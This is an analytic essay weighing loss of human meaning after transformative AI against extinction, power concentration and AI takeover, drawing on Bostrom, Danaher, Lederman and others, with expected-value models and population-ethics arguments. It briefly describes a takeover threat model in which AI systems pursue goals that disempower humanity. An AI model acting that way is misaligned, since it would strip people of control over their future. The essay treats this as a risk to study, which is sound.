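# Whether loss of meaning after transformative AI is a high-priority risk compared with other AI risks

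## What is being compared, and what "high priority" means

Some people who write about artificial intelligence worry that its success could take the meaning out of human life. If machines did nearly everything better than people, nobody would need human effort, and people might lose much of what makes their lives matter. Researchers and funders who work on AI already regard other dangers as grave, including human extinction, a takeover by AI systems, and the capture of power by a small group. It is unsettled how much priority the loss of meaning deserves relative to these.

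Two imagined futures illustrate the comparison. In the takeover future, AI systems far more capable than people pursue their own goals and either kill most of humanity or leave the survivors with no way to regain power. In the safe and rich future, the systems work as their makers hoped, and poverty and most diseases are gone. But everybody knows that a machine operates better than the surgeon, teaches better than the teacher, and helps a child with homework better than the parent does. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) explores a world of this kind. Hardly anyone would prefer the takeover future, but people with a career or a budget to allocate have to decide how much of it should go to preventing takeover and how much to making the safe and rich world worth living in.

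Both futures presuppose transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky's *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, written in 2016 for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defines this as AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. According to Luke Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, most readers took the term to mean something much smaller. To correct them, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The changes after the industrial revolution were far larger than those caused by the Black Death or the two world wars. Because the definition depends on the size of the effect, a system could meet it without matching people at everything. The worry about meaning requires a stronger assumption, that AI can do nearly all human work.

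### Keynes and the end of scarcity

The economist John Maynard Keynes described this worry in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He expected living standards in the leading countries to rise four- to eightfold within a century, enough to end the struggle for subsistence. He thought evolution had shaped people for that struggle, so mankind would be "deprived of its traditional purpose", and he feared a general "nervous breakdown". His evidence was thin. He pointed to the bored wives of well-to-do men, and to rich people without duties or ties, most of whom he thought had failed badly at leisure. But he expected people to learn to use leisure better. He also thought everybody would want some work for ages to come, and that a fifteen-hour week would satisfy most of them.

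Transformative AI threatens that remedy. Keynes wanted to share out the human work that remained, but if machines can do the last fifteen hours better too, there will be no work left that needs people. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) also compares 417 occupations and finds a change in which jobs are exposed to automation. On estimates from 2013, the most exposed jobs tended to be those that workers found less satisfying and less meaningful. On estimates from 2023, that pattern weakens or even reverses, and the exposed jobs now include teachers, therapists and senior executives. These are estimates of what AI could do, so they don't show that anyone has lost a meaningful job, but the change helps explain why Keynes's fear has returned. According to IAI's *The Japanese philosophy that could save us from AI*, the AI researcher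 Roman Yampolskiy calls this "ikigai risk", after the Japanese word for what makes life worth living.

### Meaning, happiness and life satisfaction

Meaning in life is what makes a person's life significant or worth caring about, such as purpose, achievement or mattering to others. It is narrower than the meaning *of* life, which concerns whether humanity exists for a reason. Most philosophers in the field agree that meaning is good for its own sake and comes in degrees, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007, revised June 2026). They disagree about where meaning comes from.

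On subjective accounts, meaning comes from a person's own attitudes. Her life has meaning insofar as she cares about something or reaches the goals she ranks highly. Critics reply that this counts far too many lives as meaningful, including that of a man devoted to keeping exactly 3,732 hairs on his head, provided he cares enough about it. Objective accounts hold that some pursuits are worthwhile whatever anybody thinks of them, usually citing moral action, inquiry and creative work. The philosopher Susan Wolf combines the two: "Meaning arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness." On her view, the man counting his hairs gets no meaning from his project, and neither does a charity worker from hers if she cares nothing for the good she does.

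Which account of meaning we choose matters a good deal in the safe and rich future. If caring is enough, a woman who loves her garden keeps that source of meaning no matter how well a robot could tend it. If meaning also requires making a difference, a researcher loses something when a machine would have found her cure anyway, and changing her attitude may not restore it.

In this comparison, loss of meaning is a widespread, lasting decline in meaning in life that happens because human effort is no longer needed. It excludes one person's bad year after a layoff and misery that comes from poverty or oppression, even if AI caused the poverty.

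People could lose meaning and still be happy. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that would supply whatever pleasant experiences a person wanted. Someone could be happy inside it for decades, yet very few philosophers think such a life could be meaningful. Conversely, a person who gives up much of her own welfare to help others, as people imagine Mother Teresa did, may gain meaning but lose happiness. Life satisfaction differs from both. It is a person's own rating of their life as a whole, often from 0 to 10, and someone in the machine might well give a nine.

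This makes loss of meaning hard to measure. Surveys can record how satisfied people are or how meaningful their lives feel to them. On a subjective account, feeling that your life is meaningful comes close to its being meaningful. On an objective account, even if everyone gave a rating of nine out of ten, that would not settle whether their lives were meaningful.

### The risks on the other side

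An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally permanent destruction of humanity's prospects. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) points out that a definition limited to extinction would leave out outcomes that worry analysts just as much, such as a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. One broader definition she examines covers any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future.

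Greaves adds in a footnote that a large enough loss of something other than welfare could, in principle, be an existential catastrophe. Even a safe and rich world would then be one if meaning made up a large part of the future's value and people lost it for good. Whether meaning matters that much is a moral question, and so is how bad extinction would be, which Greaves treats as controversial.

AI takeover is the best-known route to such a catastrophe. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes systems that are much smarter than people and have goals that lead them to undermine or disempower humanity. The organisation rates this as the world's most pressing problem.

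In power concentration, a small group of humans uses AI to gain and keep control over everyone else. Until now, anyone with large ambitions has needed the cooperation of many people. Rose Hadshar notes in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. A government or company with an AI workforce would not need that cooperation. It could also use that workforce to entrench itself, which raises the danger of lock-in, a state of the world that becomes very hard to reverse.

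Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well in part because they depend on people. A state that lives off taxes on its citizens' labour has a reason to listen to them, but much less of one if it lives off taxes on AI profits. As the dependence fades, people lose influence step by step, without a machine revolt or a coup. Kulveit and colleagues call this absolute disempowerment if people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy, and relative disempowerment if they stay rich in absolute terms but their share of economic influence keeps falling.

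Relative disempowerment could feel very like the safe and rich future to people living in it, since they are comfortable in both and neither world needs their labour. The difference is that people who have lost only meaning could still vote to reserve some tasks for humans or to slow the machines down, while people who have lost their influence could not make such a vote take effect. Treating the two as the same risk will make loss of meaning look more dangerous than it is by itself.

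### How to rank problems

Cause prioritisation means ranking problems by how much extra work on them would help. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* explains the three factors usually used. Scale is how much better the world would be without the problem. Neglectedness is how few people and resources are already devoted to it. Early work tends to take the easiest opportunities, so an extra person adds less to a crowded field. Tractability, or solvability, is how much progress more effort would bring.

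The factors multiply. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the more exact version, which comes to this:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The fractions stand for scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order, and the intermediate terms cancel. If loss of meaning were a hundredth the scale of AI takeover and equally tractable, it would have to receive a hundredth as many resources to rank equally.

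Neglect can raise a problem's priority only by a limited amount. Unless a thorough search shows otherwise, 80,000 Hours assumes that any problem already gets about $1 million a year, which its scoring table treats as equal to ten full-time staff. A few thousand people work on the most serious AI risks, so even the most neglected problem can have at most a roughly 300-fold advantage over them in neglectedness.

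The scale of lost meaning is hard to measure with this method. 80,000 Hours counts a sense of meaning as part of wellbeing, so losing it can count in principle. However, 80,000 Hours measures scale by extinction risk, world economic output, the incomes of the poorest two billion people and years of healthy life. An analyst would have to convert lost meaning into one of these, and 80,000 Hours concedes that its conversion rates between them are very sensitive to value judgements. The result also depends on how the analyst defines the problem. An analyst who counts all the distress of unemployment as loss of meaning makes the problem larger, but must then also count everyone who already works on unemployment.

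In October 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, changed the name of its AI programme from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI", partly to reflect a broader remit. The vast majority of the work it funded still aimed at preventing catastrophes, according to its *AI Program Update* (2025).

### Four claims in one

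Anyone who calls loss of meaning a high priority is making four claims at once:

- The loss would be large.
- It is likely.
- Extra work would reduce it.
- People have to do that work now.

The three-factor method includes both severity and probability in scale, because a risk's expected harm is the product of the two. It has no obvious place for timing. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it has no general way to account for problems that will attract much more effort later. Loss of meaning may well be one of these, since everyone would notice it once it began.

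Mass loss of meaning is usually pictured as happening only if AI does not cause an existential catastrophe, so its likelihood depends on the likelihood of catastrophe. Let *p* be the chance that transformative AI, if it arrives, leads to an existential catastrophe, and *q* the chance that people lose meaning if it does not. The two risks carry equal expected harm when loss of meaning is *p* ÷ ((1 − *p*) × *q*) times as bad as the catastrophe. For illustration, if *p* is 10% and *q* is 50%, a lasting loss of meaning would have to be more than about 22% as bad as the catastrophe to matter more in expectation. If *p* is 1% instead, the threshold falls to about 2%. The more confident someone is that AI will be safe, the stronger the case for worrying about meaning, at least in terms of scale.

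A person can accept any one of the four claims and deny the rest. Someone might think the loss is nearly certain but mild, since people get used to most things. Someone else might think it would be terrible but is unlikely. A third person might grant that the loss would be both large and likely, and still think that nobody today has any idea what would help.

Keynes came close to this last position, though he was more cheerful. He wrote that no country could look forward to the age of leisure "without a dread", yet he did not want his contemporaries to reorganise their lives around the problem. He thought how fast they reached abundance would depend partly on their determination to avoid wars, and he saw no harm in "mild preparations" in the meantime.

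## Would people's lives lose meaning if AI did everything better?

On the first set of illustrative odds above, a loss of meaning would have to be about 22% as bad as an existential catastrophe to matter as much. Philosophers disagree about whether it would be nearly that bad. Some expect people to lose almost nothing, while others think they would lose most of what makes life good. Nearly all of them consider the safe and rich future, because they want to know whether life would be good even there.

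A biologist might spend twenty-five years studying how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, only for AI systems to explain every mechanism she was studying within a year and design drugs that get around them. Hardly anyone would die of a resistant infection any more, and she would keep her income. But her work had also given her the chance to discover something first, and her discoveries had saved patients' lives. She had understood something difficult, liked the people in her laboratory, and thought of herself as a resistance researcher. People who debate whether her life would lose meaning disagree about which of these she would lose and whether anything could replace them.

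### From losing the job to losing the reason for effort

Bostrom first considers the milder problem of shallow redundancy, in which machines do virtually all paid work but people still have to do other things for themselves. He regards this as relatively superficial, and his remedy is a leisure culture that would bring people up to enjoy the arts, sport, nature, food and conversation. He gives historical precedents for such a way of life.

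At this stage the biologist has no job, but she still has to run if she wants to be fit and study if she wants to speak Portuguese. Bostrom then imagines technology that removes those needs too. Microscopic robots could condition her body while she sleeps, and AI-directed editing of her brain could teach her the language without any study. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman picks out bringing up children as a harder example from the book. If a robot would be endlessly patient with a child and a parent would sometimes snap, the parent who insisted on doing the job herself would be putting her own wishes before the child's good.

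If AI did everything better, people would be in a state of deep redundancy. Bostrom calls such a world "post-instrumental" because nobody would need human effort for any practical purpose. People do most things at least partly for a result, and for almost any result, he can describe a machine that would deliver it better, so whatever people still did would have to be worth doing for some other reason.

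The last steps require robots small enough to work inside the body and a way of writing knowledge into a brain. Machines might do all paid work for a long time before either exists. Matthew Hammerton, who reviewed the book in 2024, expects many readers to see such a futuristic problem as a low priority for now.

The philosopher John Danaher reaches part of the same conclusion without assuming any of that technology. Danaher (2019), in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, criticises work, which he defines as activity that people do for an economic reward. He argues that taking a job is often sensible for each person, but that when everybody does it, the result is a system that subjects most workers to arbitrary power and takes over their time and attention. He would be glad to see machines do this work instead. But he worries that automation will go beyond the jobs people dislike and also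 push them out of scientific discovery and the relief of suffering, which many people find deeply meaningful. Even where machines only assist, they may make success so easy that they "sever" a person's activity from the good it aims at.

Suppose the biologist carries on as a volunteer. An AI system proposes each experiment, predicts the result and writes it up, and she approves the draft. Knowledge still grows and patients still recover, but neither depends on her. Even Danaher thinks people in this position would still get a lesser form of meaning from what they do. The summary of his *Automation and Utopia* (2019) lists this obstacle to achievement among five threats from automation. Another is that people become "moral patients", who passively receive well-being and no longer bring about change themselves.

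The philosopher Lucas Scripter thinks Danaher overstates the danger. In *Meaningful Lives in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he argues that self-transformative activities, which change the person who does them, set a hard limit on what AI can take from people's intellectual and moral lives. A machine could write a wise book about forgiveness, but it couldn't forgive the biologist's brother for her. It could explain resistance completely, but she would still have to think the explanation through to understand it. On this view, she has lost her discoveries but can still understand things and become a better person.

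This is a good answer to Danaher, because the machines he describes produce results in the world, but it is weaker against Bostrom, who describes machines that could change the person directly. If an overnight edit could give the biologist the patience or the understanding, Scripter's limit holds only if it matters how she got them. Many people would say it does, and would think less of courage that came from a pill. But they would then be valuing effort that nobody has to make, and would need to explain why optional effort is worth anything.

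### Purposes that people give themselves

Bostrom suggests several things people might still do, and Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* arranges them by how strict a person is about cheating. Someone with no objection to cheating could live in safe, permanent bliss and could add an artificial feeling of deep meaning. Someone who objects to manufactured feelings could spend centuries with an improved mind, enjoying art or learning the truths of a finished science. Someone who wants drama and the possibility of failure could climb Everest. A machine could take her to the summit instead, but climbers can already take a helicopter and don't count that as climbing.

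Someone who wants to make a difference to other people is harder to satisfy. One of Bostrom's ideas is that a climber's friend could pledge to be sad unless the climber reaches the top, so that reaching it would spare the friend real unhappiness. The reviewer finds this a little gimmicky and suggests that playing for a team the whole community cares about would be more natural. Bostrom's last resort is ritual and remembrance. A robot can't fast on Yom Kippur on a believer's behalf, and only a grandmother's descendants can fulfill her wish to be remembered by them.

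The biologist could benefit from much of this. She could study the complete theory of resistance with a better brain than she has now, and might enjoy it more than she enjoyed her small part in building it. She could also join a club that solves old problems without assistance, but no patient's survival would depend on her.

Danaher now also recommends withdrawing into a life of games, family and friendship. In his earlier paper *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2017), he wanted people to merge with their machines so that they could stay useful. He came to think that this was uncertain to succeed and might force everyone back into the world of work. He follows the philosopher Bernard Suits in defining play as voluntarily overcoming unnecessary obstacles, and adds that a game must be trivial, meaning that winning serves no higher purpose. The skills and friendships that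 players form can still be real. He also argues that a craftsperson's life is a good one and that money and practical demands distort it, so it should go best in a world without them.

Some psychological evidence supports this. *Against frictionless AI* reports that people who put effort into a task value the product more highly and find the task more personally significant. So effort doesn't have to be necessary to feel worthwhile. That is encouraging for the biologist's club, although people may feel differently about a difficulty they know they could remove at any moment.

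The Astral Codex Ten reviewer doubts that sport would survive in the most advanced version of Bostrom's world. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could read your genes and predict exactly how much you would lift after two years, most of the suspense would disappear. If people had artificial bodies, the winner would be whoever could afford the best one. The reviewer prefers Bostrom's passing suggestion of zones where the technology doesn't work and a climber who falls really dies. So artificial purpose seems easiest to find in shallow redundancy, where people need it least, and harder to find as technology takes away their other sources of purpose.

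Knell and Rüther take a position between Danaher and his critics. In *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work*, they accept that automation creates an "achievement gap", in which people no longer play a crucial part in producing valuable results. They reject a life of games as the solution, but conclude that a life without paid work can still be meaningful enough in certain other ways, even though it loses some sources of meaning.

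### Does it matter who does the good?

The dispute about games stems from a disagreement about whether people need to make a difference in the world for their lives to be meaningful. In *Does meaning require authorship?*, Gervet thinks that many people do. A scientist wants to make the discovery herself, and a doctor wants to be the one who saves the patient. People in an automated world might have plenty to do and still find that the future no longer depends on them.

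The philosopher Thaddeus Metz has a well-known theory that supports this. It makes meaning depend on being oriented towards the good in a way that actually produces value, and Bostrom acknowledges that people in deep redundancy could not meet that condition. He replies that they could still be oriented towards the good by loving and appreciating it, and that they would have better opportunities to do so than anyone has now. He develops his own theory, on which that can be enough for meaning. Hammerton points out that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend this theory against its rivals. The theory shows that life in utopia could be highly meaningful on at least one plausible account, but it gives someone who finds Metz's account more convincing little reason to switch.

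Lederman separates two things that the biologist might miss, being first and being useful. He once thought that losing discovery could be irreparable for humanity, since nobody can be the first to see what someone has already seen. A thought experiment about Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, changed his mind. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years earlier, nobody would think Fleming's life any worse, because he still relieved an enormous amount of suffering. Lederman concludes that discoveries matter for what they bring about.

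But in this story the alien never treated anybody on Earth, so Fleming still has his patients. The AI systems that finished the biologist's field also took over her patients. If Lederman is right, the biologist should mind very little about coming second and a good deal about no longer helping anyone.

He accepts that meeting other people's significant needs through work is good in itself and that the end of such work would be a real loss, but he denies that it would be a loss overall. Much work is bad for the people who do it, and he thinks it would be strangely narcissistic to regret the end of disease because it deprived you of the chance to be a hero. That seems to be a good reason for the biologist not to want the infections back. But a firefighter can be glad of a year without fires and still find it rather empty, and the biologist's life may likewise have less meaning than before.

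Some kinds of usefulness might survive. Lederman suggests that when people help each other with small things, the value of the help may outweigh a robot's ability to do it better. A woman in hospital may want her sister to visit, and a more entertaining visitor is no substitute. Parents and friends could still be useful in this way, but the biologist would not regain the usefulness she had when strangers needed her.

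### Would people get used to it?

The heads of two leading AI companies think people would adapt. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggests that hunter-gatherers might have thought life without hunting meaningless, and might have seen no purpose in our well-fed society. Sam Altman of OpenAI expects future jobs to look as "fake" to us as ours would to a subsistence farmer, but has no doubt that they will feel important and satisfying to the people who do them. Lederman quotes both. The argument is that we are probably wrong about our descendants' lives, just as people in the past would have been wrong about ours.

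Amodei's second argument is that most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and it doesn't seem to bother them much. He adds that people enjoy many activities that have no economic value. Both points are from a passage of *Machines of Loving Grace* reproduced in the blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024). In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he calls human purpose "a matter of attitude" and says that people need to stop tying their self-worth to the economic value they produce. But he concedes that society might handle the change badly.

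The historical argument is weaker than it looks. When hunters became farmers, and farmers' grandchildren became clerks, other people still needed their work. History shows that people can move from one kind of useful activity to another and still find meaning. It is much weaker evidence about a whole society in which nobody is useful, although retired and unemployed people offer a partial comparison. Altman's version of the argument is also about how life will feel, which settles the question only if meaning is subjective.

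Coming second to a machine may also differ from coming second to a person. The fortieth-best surgeon in a country isn't troubled by the thirty-nine better ones, because they are busy and her patients need her. Amodei acknowledges that people who aren't the best can, for now, still contribute and find meaning in doing so. But if AI were cheap enough to copy for every patient, she would have no one left to treat. Amodei's point would still hold for her piano playing, which she could enjoy even if she played badly, because she never played for anyone else's benefit.

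David Chapman, who writes about meaning, is more optimistic still. In *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, Chapman (2026) imagines that superintelligence averts disaster and solves our problems, and he doubts that even "much" meaning would disappear. Particular meanings fade all the time and new ones replace them, as when a love affair or a public controversy that once seemed important comes to matter very little. Chapman also thinks only a minority find their work meaningful. Many others find the tasks tedious but like the company. He thinks they could keep that company after AI, in something like a much improved village, and that life might even become far more meaningful.

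If Chapman is right about that minority, most people have less to lose than the biologist does. Professors write many of the essays on this subject, and they may not be typical. But Chapman is confident that new meanings always spring up because of the same kind of history that Amodei relies on. Chapman also argues that people go wrong when they look for absolute or cosmic meaning, which no world offers, with or without AI. The biologist, though, wanted her patients to live because of something she did, and she could want that without looking for cosmic meaning.

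Lederman agrees with the optimists about his grandchildren but not about himself. He compares the end of needed work to the decline of the dialects of Val Camonica, an Alpine valley where his wife's family lives. Families there had words for every stage in the life of a chestnut, and a name for each stretch of the path up to the summer pastures. Young people now drive up, too fast to name the places along the way. Even the old don't want to go back fifty years, when they couldn't be sure of a meal, but they grieve for what is disappearing. Lederman thinks people could reasonably grieve the end of needed work in the same way, even in a world that was better overall.

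His answer shows that "adapt" is ambiguous. A society can adapt because its members get used to a change, or because they die and their children never knew anything else. The hunter-gatherer argument supports only the second. We may be content without hunting, but that isn't evidence that the last hunters were content to live without it. Lederman adds that this change could be much faster than earlier ones. People had most of a lifetime to get used to the washing machine and the air conditioner, whereas AI might bring a century of progress in a few years.

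Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, turns this into a general argument about people who live through the change. He responds to philosophers who say that hobbies, families and civic groups can supply whatever meaning work now does. He grants that these are sources of meaning, and even that work matters so much only because of how our societies happen to be organised, but he gives two reasons why they may not make up for the loss.

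One reason is the society around the person who loses her job. Paid work gives people a way to contribute and a status that others respect. While most of her neighbours still have jobs, a person without one may come to see herself as a failure, however good her hobbies are. The other reason is her own history. People build their commitments over decades, and Scripter draws on theories that locate meaning in the long projects and identities that result. A lorry driver who loves life on the road can't simply decide to care as much about pottery.

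Scripter distinguishes a "meaning whack", the sudden loss of a source of meaning in one life, from a "meaning wipe", the loss of a whole kind of source, such as a skill or a role. The biologist suffers both. She could have moved to another laboratory if hers were the only one to close, but now nobody needs laboratories. She might take up the cello, which gives many people a great deal of meaning, but at fifty-five, with no training and no particular love of music, she may get very little from it. Scripter calls this the accessibility problem, and it is a reason to doubt that a basic income would be enough on its own.

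He says at one point that nothing elsewhere can compensate for the loss, but his argument supports only the weaker claim that, for some people, nothing will readily compensate for it. He accepts that people can form new identities, and that especially adaptable people may do so easily. He also limits the argument to the period before a mature post-work society exists. Children who grow up in that society will not have built their identities around careers such as twenty-five years of work on antibiotic resistance.

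One of Lederman's worries would outlast the transition. He feels part of humanity's joint projects because he understands enough of what the best scientists and artists are doing. If AI does work that people can't follow, he expects to lose that feeling, and people born later might never have it, even though they grew up with AI. This could happen without nanobots or brain editing.

### How much of what makes life good would go

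Lederman also describes "hardline pessimists", who think that nothing could make up for the end of needed work. On his reading of Karl Marx's 1844 notebooks, people fully realise their nature only by producing what others need and so coming to recognise themselves in others. If that were true, the biologist would have lost almost everything. Lederman rejects the theory, partly because he suspects that he and Marx have mistaken their upbringing for the fundamental values of human life. That explains why someone might believe the theory, but it doesn't show that the theory is false.

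The positions differ in what they take from the biologist, and that gives a rough idea of the size of loss each implies.

| Position | What the biologist loses | Implied size |
|---|---|---|
| Chapman | Some meanings, which new ones replace | Near zero, perhaps a gain |
| Amodei and Altman | Her economic role | Small, if society handles the change well |
| Bostrom | Every practical reason for effort | Small if appreciating the good is enough, larger if not |
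| Scripter in 2022 | Some achievements, but not her own growth | Partial |
| Lederman | Needed work and a part in joint projects | Real, but smaller than the gains |
| Scripter in 2026 | A life's project that she can't readily replace | Large for some people during the transition |
| Danaher | The link between her effort and results in the world | Large in science and moral work, with games and friendship left |
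| Hardline pessimists | Being needed | Most of what makes life good |

To compare these with the 22% threshold, we need two quantities:

loss = (share of a life's goodness that comes from meaning) × (fraction of that meaning that goes)

Suppose a catastrophe would take away everything that makes people's lives good. If meaning makes up 40% of that and people lose half of their meaning, the loss is 20% as large, slightly below the threshold. If meaning makes up a quarter and people lose a tenth of it, the loss is 2.5%. A strong pessimist might put both figures at 80% and get 64%. Nobody has measured either figure. Hammerton makes a related complaint about *Deep Utopia*, which suggests that rich experiences might make up for a lack of meaning but doesn't explain how to weigh one against the other.

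Someone deciding what to work on has to compare a future in which people tried to protect meaning with one in which they didn't. Benefits that exist in both futures, such as new antibiotics, can't offset the loss of meaning in that comparison. Lederman counts these benefits when he concludes that the new world could be far better than ours, because he is comparing the future with the present. His conclusion could be true even if the loss of meaning made the future a great deal worse than it might have been.

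Sometimes, though, the benefit and the loss can't be separated. A government could give the biologist her purpose back by reserving research on resistance for humans, but patients would die while she looked for the answer. Hardly anyone would accept that trade, so this part of her loss gives little reason to act, however much it hurts her. There is more reason to act when meaning can be protected with little harm to other people, for instance by giving workers more time to build new lives before they lose their jobs.

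How long the loss lasts also matters. In Scripter's 2026 paper, it falls mainly on people who built their lives around work before the change. Some of them might lose half of what makes life good, but the loss could still end when they die. Whether such a widespread but temporary loss could matter as much as a permanent catastrophe depends on how much weight later generations get.

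## How moral views change the ranking

Two people who agree about everything AI will do could still disagree ten-thousandfold about how much a loss of meaning matters. Suppose they both expect a century in which people lose a tenth of what makes life good, ending when generations grow up who don't miss being needed. One of them cares only about people alive today, for whom the loss would last the rest of their lives. The other gives equal weight to everyone who might live over the next million years, and the loss would last for one ten-thousandth of that time.

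### A model of three risks

As before, *q* is the chance that people lose meaning if they survive, but *p* now covers only human extinction, which costs the whole future. Let *d* be the share of a surviving future's value that a loss of meaning would take away. The expected costs are:

extinction = *p*

loss of meaning = (1 − *p*) × *q* × *d*

If *p* is 5% and *q* is 40%, extinction reduces the expected value of the future by 5% and loss of meaning reduces it by 0.38 × *d*. The two reductions are equal when *d* is about 13%. If *d* is 10%, loss of meaning reduces expected value by 3.8%, about three quarters as much as extinction.

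Those figures assume that the loss is permanent. If humanity has a million years ahead of it and people regain meaning after 100, the figure for loss of meaning drops to 0.0000038, about 1/13,000 of the figure for extinction. The result changes again if we count only people alive today and assume they have 40 years left on average. Extinction would take all 40 years and a century without meaning would spoil all 40, so the ratio returns to about three quarters.

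Suppose power concentration has a 10% chance of happening if humanity survives, and would permanently destroy 30% of the future's value. With a 95% chance of survival, its expected loss is 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.0285. That is less than the expected loss from a permanent loss of meaning, but the two would be equal if power concentration destroyed 40% of the future's value.

| What counts | Extinction | Power concentration | Loss of meaning |
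|---|---|---|---|
| The whole future, if meaning never returns | 0.05 | 0.0285 | 0.038 |
| The whole future, if meaning returns after 100 years | 0.05 | 0.0285 | 0.0000038 |
| The remaining 40 years of people alive today | 0.05 | 0.0285 | 0.038 |

All of these inputs are assumptions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reports that experts' guesses at the chance of extinction alone run from 0% to almost 100%. Adding the three losses together would also be a mistake, because the same regime could deprive people of both power and purpose.

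The economists Growiec and Prettner built a welfare model in which even a small chance of extinction justifies heavy spending on safety, and a planner acting for humanity would often prefer not to build transformative AI at all. That result reverses only if utility can rise without limit as people get richer. A planner who also expected people to lose meaning in that richer world would have even less reason to hurry towards it. The risks of extinction and lost meaning therefore both count against building the technology, but they compete for money and researchers.

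### Counting every life that could exist

On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of the wellbeing of everyone in it. A total utilitarian who is also a longtermist uses the first two rows of the table, and it matters enormously to them which row is right. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a blogger who describes himself as a utilitarian, points out in *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI* that on standard accounts, a civilisation that didn't try to create as many well-off lives as possible could lose most of the value within its reach.

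Many of those lives might not be human. In *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill, of the research organisation Forethought, writes that he expects almost all future beings to be digital. They could copy themselves quickly, live on less energy and travel between stars far more easily than people. If only one being in a thousand were human, a permanent loss of human meaning would count as a loss of 0.000038 instead of 0.038. The digital minds would be doing the work, so they wouldn't suffer from being unnecessary, though they might have bad lives for other reasons.

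A total utilitarian would also see human extinction as a smaller loss if the AI that killed everyone went on to build a civilisation of happy digital minds, because those minds would count too. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a written discussion held during the Effective Altruism Forum's March 2025 debate on extinction, MacAskill distinguished human extinction from total extinction, in which no intelligent life from Earth is left. He thought it at least 80% likely that a world taken over by AI would contain many conscious AIs. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, expected a single system with no consciousness, which would leave nothing of value. A total utilitarian would have to settle that disagreement to say how bad an AI takeover would be.

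MacAskill has doubts about this way of counting. He described a solar system where happy, free people live in peace for five billion years. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people use, that future contains less than one part in 10²² of the possible value, because humanity could reach about 10²² stars. A gamble with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a utopia twenty times the size would then be better than being certain of that future, because the gamble has twice the expected value. MacAskill finds this hard to accept, but he thinks the alternatives have serious problems too.

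The million-year figure is also open to question. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, noted in the same symposium that the case for longtermism depends heavily on a "time of perils", a dangerous period after which humanity is safe. Without one, preventing extinction now only postpones it. If the risk of extinction stayed at 5% per century, humanity could expect to last about 2,000 more years. Extinction would then be about 26 times as bad as a loss of meaning that lasted 100 years, rather than 13,000 times as bad.

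### Counting people who will exist anyway

Person-affecting views don't count the loss of the million years of future lives as part of what makes extinction bad. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher who took part in the symposium, summed up his own version with the slogan "Make people happy, not make happy people." Extinction would be terrible for the billions of people it killed, but on his view nobody is worse off for never having been born.

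If only people alive today count, loss of meaning is about three quarters as bad as extinction. But St Jules also wants things to go well for whoever will in fact exist, and if humanity survives, future people will greatly outnumber those alive today. On this view, extinction takes about 40 years of life from each living person, while a loss of meaning harms everyone who lives through it. If the population stays constant, a loss lasting 100 years would be nearly twice as bad as extinction, and one lasting a million years would be 19,000 times as bad.

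This view raises the priority of loss of meaning more than any other does, but it raises the priority of power concentration just as much. If a small group held power for a million years while everyone else regained meaning within a century, power concentration would be about 7,500 times worse than loss of meaning.

MacAskill objected that almost anything we do changes who is born later, so our actions don't benefit any particular future person. St Jules replied that some person-affecting views can avoid this problem. On these views, it is better for a person with a better life to exist than for a different person with a worse one, but neither has to exist.

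Mogensen argued against an idea behind all these views, that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. In the table below, A to D are possible worlds, the numbers show how well each person's life goes, and a dash means the person never exists.

| World | Ann | Bob | Cal | Dee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −2 | – | – |
| B | 5 | – | 2 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2 | – |
| D | 5 | −2 | 6 | – |

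B looks clearly better than A, because it has two lives worth living in place of one that isn't. B and C are equally good, because each has one person at 5 and two at 2. D contains the same three people as C and is no worse overall. (Mogensen calls D better because its total is higher. With these numbers both totals are 9, but the argument still works.) So if B is better than A, D is better than A too. But D is A with Cal added, so either adding a happy person made the world better or B wasn't better than A. Mogensen finds the second option absurd.

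Lukas Gloor replied in the discussion that no single scale covers both existing and merely possible people, and that which world is better depends on who already exists and what the options are. Mogensen answers such replies by arguing that the worlds might come about without anyone choosing them, in which case there are no options. His argument is hard to avoid for anyone who wants to rank whole outcomes. It is less of a problem for the view that people have no duty to create happy people, a kind of view he considers much more plausible.

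### When happiness isn't enough

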